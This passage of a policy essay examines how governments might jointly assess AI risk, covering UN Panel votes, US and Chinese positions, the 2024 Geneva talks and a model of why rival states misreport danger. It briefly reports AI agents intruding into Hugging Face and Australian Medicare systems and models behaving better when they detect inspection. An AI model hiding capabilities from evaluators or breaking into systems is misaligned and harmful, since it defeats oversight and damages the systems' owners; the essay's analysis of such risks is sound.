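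Rival states can collect some of the data themselves by testing open-weight models and photographing large data centres, but closed models, like Iraq's undeclared buildings, are harder to examine from outside. An intrusion by an AI agent, like an underground explosion, leaves traces in somebody else's territory, so Hugging Face could report an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But the victim has to be monitoring its systems, and in the Medicare case Australia apparently learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

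Holding trials before a political agreement is the easiest condition to meet. The institutes of allied countries already hold joint exercises, but China does not take part. Washington and Beijing could rehearse their incident channel by sending each other 20 invented alerts and recording how long officials took to understand them. This would reveal no secrets and require no agreement on how to regulate AI. Brazil and Norway have proposed an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, inspired by the seismologists. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, their representatives stressed that such work is neither a substitute for disarmament nor a condition of it.

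However, the seismologists' pace would be far too slow for AI. Their first two trials were six and a half years apart. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double 16 times in six and a half years. An AI group would have to run trials every few months and accept that many would be crude.

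Rivals could jointly answer a narrow question, such as whether a given model can complete a given simulated attack. But inspectors could easily repeat the mistake made in Iraq by certifying every declared model while a company trained an undeclared one. Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper problem that general-purpose AI is hard to assess with the step-by-step risk models nuclear engineers have used since an American reactor study of 1975. Those models work when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail, but general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and its errors can look like correct answers.

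Some sceptics therefore think that the nuclear and climate comparisons mislead. They have a good case about the technology. AI becomes three times more potent each year, unlike plutonium, and a model can behave better when it detects that it is being inspected, which a bomb cannot do. Belfield, who favours the nuclear comparison, says that his proposals would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Climate science also differs from AI assessment because no company owns the atmosphere and most climate data is public.

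The comparisons are more useful as guides to procedure. Anyone who has watched two institutes argue over test settings would recognise the Soviet refusal to look at data from what they considered the wrong seismometers, and the American fear of hidden tests. In 1959 Latter presented a theory that a large cavern could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300, which made the planned network look almost useless. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but suggested a factor below 300. Evaluation awareness could similarly make tests of AI look worthless. Nobody yet knows how much dangerous capability it can conceal, but rival institutes could measure this on open-weight models without waiting for a treaty.

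## What governments say about who should assess AI

American and Chinese institutes could start comparing their tests next month if their governments allowed it. The best public evidence of whether governments want a shared assessment is their speeches, votes and joint statements. A speech shows what a government wants others to hear, a vote publicly commits it to a position, and a joint statement shows how much all the signatories were willing to agree to.

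The public record is good evidence of governments' interests, but it can't show what intelligence services have told ministers in private or what a government really intends. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the people who now predict death by AI had earlier predicted death by global warming. He has also called the risks a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Two days before the General Assembly speech, his treasury secretary had proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether Trump doubts the danger but lets his officials prepare for it anyway, or takes it more seriously than he admits.

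### The vote on the Panel's members

The clearest vote on who should assess AI took place on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN Panel. The Assembly filled two seats on another UN body without a vote at the same meeting, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote.

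The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This is an odd objection to the Panel, which can't regulate anything and isn't allowed to prescribe policy. It makes more sense if the US government expects an assessment to lead eventually to rules.

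Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject one name without rejecting the other 39. The UN's summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

Several of the Panel's supporters also made requests of it. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire their own skills and equipment) as a "core issue". Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. The 117 governments agreed on who should sit on the Panel, but some already wanted it to focus on different subjects, and their votes don't commit them to accepting its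 findings.

### Common methods or national expertise

An ninh Thủ đô reported that Guterres called in November 2026 for agreement on basic standards and methods for assessing risk, leading to a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He argued that people trust aircraft, medicines and nuclear power because governments hold the manufacturers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard. He supports a shared assessment on the grounds that no country, company or field of research can see the whole picture alone. He has also said that fear takes hold quickly and trust breaks down when facts are missing.

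Guterres's speeches can also support his opponents' case. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Panel that it would help governments move "from competing claims to shared facts", and then to solutions such as effective guardrails. A government that fears those guardrails therefore has a reason to resist the fact-finding that could lead to them.

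European governments mostly side with him. The EU considers the UN an appropriate forum for dealing with the global effects of new technology, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, an article from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them. Two months later, Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, called for developers to test models before releasing them, independent evaluators to examine them, and governments to share information about incidents, according to the Latvian news site Mixnews.

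The strongest European argument for a common standard is that governments lack the power to inspect AI models abroad, even when the danger crosses borders. An institute in Paris can't order a company in San Francisco to open a model for testing, but a common standard might require the company to do so. Europe also has relatively little to lose, because it has few frontier developers and its companies must already comply with the AI Act. If other countries adopted similar duties, foreign competitors would lose an advantage over European companies.

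Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". As the American alternative, he proposed that international bodies share good practice so that each country can build up its own expertise, according to The Indian Express. *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (SpaceDaily, 2026) reports his warning that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back the use of AI.

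There are good arguments for having national governments assess AI themselves. Officials learn things from running a model that they would not learn from negotiating about one. A national government answers to its voters and can repeal a bad rule in a year, whereas a mistake in a global treaty would bind everyone and might last for decades. A country that leads in AI also has reason to suspect that countries behind it will support any rules that slow it down.

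But the United States has done little to build its own expertise. Its testing centre has a small budget and had stopped publishing research by November. Washington also recommends sovereignty to other countries partly to sell American products. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation urged countries to build sovereign AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad (2026). A finance ministry that followed this advice could choose its supplier but might be unable to examine what it bought.

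The United States is open to some cooperation. In May 2026 an American official told the Council that his government's policy was "not a rejection of multilateralism", according to the UN. Sharing good practice could easily include methods for testing models, which the American centre already compares with those of allied institutes. Governments disagree most about bodies in which every state can take part.

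### Whose rules

China says that the world should give equal importance to development and security. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance based on consensus as soon as possible, with technical standards and arrangements for emergencies. He described resistance to this as an attempt by "some major powers" to preserve their technological superiority, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which cited Politico. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly, "We're leading now over China by a lot," and said that the United States would keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

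China's best argument is about fairness, because a country that can't buy the best chips has little reason to accept safety limits written by those who refuse to sell them. Fu said in December 2024 that AI is not a pie for a small group to divide, and that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

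China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but it has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and his government offered Shanghai as a possible headquarters. At the UN, China's diplomats work through a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Ambassador Fu Cong addressed its members in May (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). These efforts could help poorer countries and also win China friends and customers, much as American technology exports do for the United States.

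Despite their rivalry, the American and Chinese governments would both object to an assessment that counted only dangers. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled with approval an American effort to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The two governments would disagree about what else to count. China would include the harm that export controls do to countries without advanced chips, and the United States would include the growth that regulation prevents.

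Russia's main complaint is that Western states want to write rules for everybody. In September 2025 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Security Council that the race to outpace geopolitical rivals could cause "existential risks, like the arms race, to humanity", according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. But he thought the Council was the wrong place to discuss it. A year later Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

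In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Because abstentions don't count, the draft passed with the support of only 44% of the countries that took part. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it, according to CNews, and their involvement may have put off some governments that liked the text. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

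Sputnik and CNews report the Western objections only in the words of Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, who called them pretexts. He said the resistance was strongest over technology sharing and development aid. A Western government could have voted no because it didn't want to share technology, because it didn't want to hand Russia a success, or because it thought the Panel and the Global Dialogue already covered the subject.

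The draft explicitly leaves out military AI. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, had said in October that existing international law was enough for military AI and that he saw no convincing grounds for further limits, according to Mosregtoday, which cited TASS. Russia is fighting a war with drones, so it has an obvious interest in that position. But many countries without that interest share Russia's dislike of rules made by a few countries.

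India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, complained in November of "technology denial" and of states that use export controls and licensing for "strategic one-upmanship", according to ETV Bharat. He said countries of the global South should not be mere consumers of AI with no say in how others develop and regulate it. India supports cooperation through the UN as long as it respects national priorities. It also used the debate to ask for more permanent and elected seats on the Security Council, where it has long wanted a permanent seat.

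Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made a similar argument to the Council about standards, saying that developing countries should not merely receive norms they had little part in shaping. This matters for assessment because assessors have to choose which harms to measure. A panel drawn mainly from countries with AI companies might study in detail whether a model can attack a bank in London, but not whether it gives safe medical advice in Lingala.

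The number of delegations that mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate rose from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026, according to Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the 2026 debate.

### What the companies asked for

The executives who spoke to the Security Council in September 2026 wanted more international assessment than most of the governments there. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could examine frontier models and check each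 other's promises. Bengio called for a common definition of an incident.

Altman argued that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" have cooperated before when a powerful new technology required it, according to The Korea Times. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

These proposals would also suit the companies. If governments set the standard, a developer that meets it can share the blame with them when something goes wrong, and OpenAI can afford an expensive test more easily than a new competitor can. Delangue asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did) and greater use of open-source tools. His company hosts open models, so he would benefit from that too. The proposals may still be right, and the companies could start on several of them without waiting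 for a treaty. For example, OpenAI could give its agent traces to a few foreign institutes.

### Whether the Security Council has a role

Governments disagree about whether the Security Council should deal with AI. Some members think a body responsible for peace has to keep up with technology to prevent threats. Others want to avoid duplication and prefer the General Assembly and specialised forums, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A European diplomat told Reuters before the September 2026 meeting that the danger of AI slipping out of control falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate".

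Polyansky had called the discussion premature and complained of an unnatural tilt towards the West in the Council's membership, according to TASS's Russian-language report of his speech. The membership did tilt towards the West, since six of the fifteen members at the time belonged to NATO, whereas NATO countries make up only a sixth of the UN. But the West could not have forced a decision through, because Russia has a veto. Russia can't veto a debate, though, and debates influence which dangers other governments take seriously.

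Russia's position has also shifted. In October 2024 the Security Council adopted a statement committing it to consider scientific advances more systematically, which required the consent of all fifteen members, including Russia. In September 2025 Russia thought it was too early for a debate on AI.

Supporters of a role for the Council have taken a modest step that avoids the dispute. Greece, Latvia and eight other members, ten of the Council's fifteen, created an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which was due to meet for the first time in November 2026, according to the Egyptian news site El-Balad. Latvia's ambassador said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this was a task for the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. According to the Stimson Center, the joint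 statement by Slovenia and three other members in December 2025 urged states to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks" but took no position on who should govern AI.

The best reason to involve the Council is that, unlike the Panel, it may investigate any situation that could lead to friction between states, including one that involves military AI. The UN Charter gives it this power. If an AI agent entered a foreign army's network, the Council could in principle send investigators. But the United States and China could each block an inquiry into an agent from one of its own companies, and agents from those companies are the most likely to need an inquiry. The Council is better placed to investigate incidents that involve no permanent member, or to receive someone else's findings quickly.

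### Geneva in 2024

In the only dedicated American–Chinese talks on AI before 2026, an argument about danger turned into one about trade. Presidents Biden and Xi authorised the talks when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, and a large American delegation arrived in Geneva in 2024 with high hopes.

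Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They soon moved on to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

American experts still disagree about whether the Chinese officials meant what they said. Sullivan thinks they largely did. He says China's companies concentrated on putting AI into factories and services, so losing control of a far more capable system seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in such systems or ignorant of their risks. He thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power,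 and that Chinese engineers were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". The newspaper adds that in earlier negotiations Beijing presented itself as the weaker party and won concessions that Washington later regretted.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a common suspicion in Washington that China's talk of AI applications hides a secret programme. The suspicion is hard to disprove, since China would make the same speeches whether or not it had one. The account names only American participants and experts, and the Chinese officials might remember the talks differently.

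That November, despite the failure, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By May 2026, alarm over Mythos had led officials from both countries to consider an emergency channel again, which they announced in September.

### Why rivals misreport danger

Two governments can agree on how dangerous AI is and still have reasons to mislead each other about it. Suppose one state leads in AI and another follows. If neither restricts AI, each will suffer a loss of 10 with probability *p*. A restriction that both observe would prevent the loss, but it would reduce the leader's payoff by 6 and the follower's by only 2, because the leader has more to give up.

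Each state compares its expected loss, 10*p*, with its cost:

Leader wants the restriction if 10*p* > 6, or *p* > 0.6.

Follower wants the restriction if 10*p* > 2, or *p* > 0.2.

At *p* = 0.4, both expect to lose 4 without a restriction. The leader won't give up 6 to avoid that loss, but the follower will give up 2, so they want opposite policies even though they agree on the facts.

Suppose that a joint body averages the two governments' estimates and imposes the restriction if the average is above 0.4. If both report honestly, the average is exactly 0.4 and there is no restriction. The follower can get the restriction by reporting 0.5. The leader expects this and reports 0.2, the follower raises its report to 0.7, and so on until one reports 0 and the other 1. The average is then 0.5, as it would be for any true value of *p* between 0.2 and 0.6.

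| True value of *p* | What the leader wants | What the follower wants | What they have reason to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No restriction | No restriction | Both report a small danger |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | No restriction | Restriction | Leader reports a small danger, follower a large one |
| Above 0.6 | Restriction | Restriction | Both report a large danger |

Honest governments suffer too. If the follower sincerely believes that *p* is 0.7, the leader can't distinguish its report from an inflated 0.4.

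An outsider who knew the costs could still learn something from the reports. A warning from the leader would be strong evidence that *p* is above 0.6, because the leader has no reason to give one otherwise. Reassurance from the follower would suggest that *p* is below 0.2. But when the leader plays the danger down and the follower plays it up, the outsider learns only that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.6.

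The speeches of September 2026 fit this last pattern fairly well, with the United States rejecting global control and China asking for it. Geneva does not fit, because the follower dismissed the danger. Perhaps the Chinese officials really thought *p* was small, or they may have expected a different restriction from the one in the example. If limits froze China in second place, its loss from them might have been 8 instead of 2, and it would have wanted them only if *p* was above 0.8. At *p* = 0.4 it would have had good reason to call the danger academic. Sullivan's remark about a trap supports the second explanation. To interpret a government's statement about the danger of AI, readers therefore need to know what restriction that government expects as a result.

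The example is much simpler than reality. It assumes that both governments know *p* and keep their promises. Real governments would also worry that the other side would accept a restriction and then break it.

### Making reports easier to believe

Joint tests limit how far each state can exaggerate. If institutes from both states ran the same tests and agreed that *p* was between 0.3 and 0.5, the leader could no longer claim 0.05 or the follower 0.9. They would still want different policies, but they would be arguing about who should bear the losses, which negotiators can address. At *p* = 0.5, a restriction would leave the follower better off by 3 and the leader worse off by 1. If the follower offered a trade concession worth 2, both would gain 1. At *p* = 0.4, the follower's gain of 2 would only just cover the leader's loss of 2, so no concession could leave both better off. A fairly small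 improvement in the estimate can therefore determine whether there is anything to negotiate.

The argument for neutral experts is that they would bear neither state's losses and so have less reason to misreport. Ukraine's abstention showed that governments may not agree on who is neutral. Neutral experts also need evidence, and if the leading state supplies most of it, that state's bias can shape the evidence before the experts see it and so affect their estimate. Publishing the Panel's working procedures, as Britain requested, would help readers check how its members had handled data from an interested party.

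The third remedy is to keep facts apart from policy. In the example, the estimate is worth distorting because it automatically triggers a restriction. If a body only published *p* and left every government free to decide, misreporting would bring less benefit, though still some, since voters, allies and investors would read the estimate too. Guterres told the Panel that its work was scientific, whereas the earlier advisory body had dealt with policy. His hope that shared facts will lead to guardrails is reasonable, but he might get more honest reports if he discussed guardrails in a separate forum.

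### Countries that cannot check

Most countries use AI systems that other countries build, and they can't estimate the danger themselves. In 2024 the UN's advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none.

These countries also have different things at stake. The International Monetary Fund said in July 2026 that AI could add about 4% to the economy of sub-Saharan Africa over ten years under the right conditions. A government hoping for that growth may worry more about a restriction than about the danger it is meant to prevent, especially if the restriction keeps the best models out of its market. But developing countries are also exposed to attack, and the Stimson Center warns that they could take on vulnerabilities faster than they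 gain capabilities if they adopt AI without basic cybersecurity.

Depending on foreign models can be awkward even for a well-equipped company. Delangue told the Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. It had engineers who could judge what the model was doing, but a hospital or tax office usually doesn't.

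Guterres wants the Panel to let every state "engage on an equal footing", whatever its level of technology, Newsday reported. A public report narrows the gap between states, but a ministry still needs people who can tell whether the findings apply to the system it has bought. Guterres has therefore proposed a global fund for training and equipment. Britain has promised £58 million for work that includes helping six African countries, according to the United Nations. At the same Council debate in December 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li suggested a multilateral research institute that would pool resources across countries.

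Sharing a testing institute is probably the most realistic option for small states. Almost any government could afford a hundred attempts at UK AISI's simulated attack, but skilled testers and permission to test closed models without their safeguards are much scarcer. Twenty countries could together employ a proper team, and a developer would find it harder to refuse their joint request because they are all customers.
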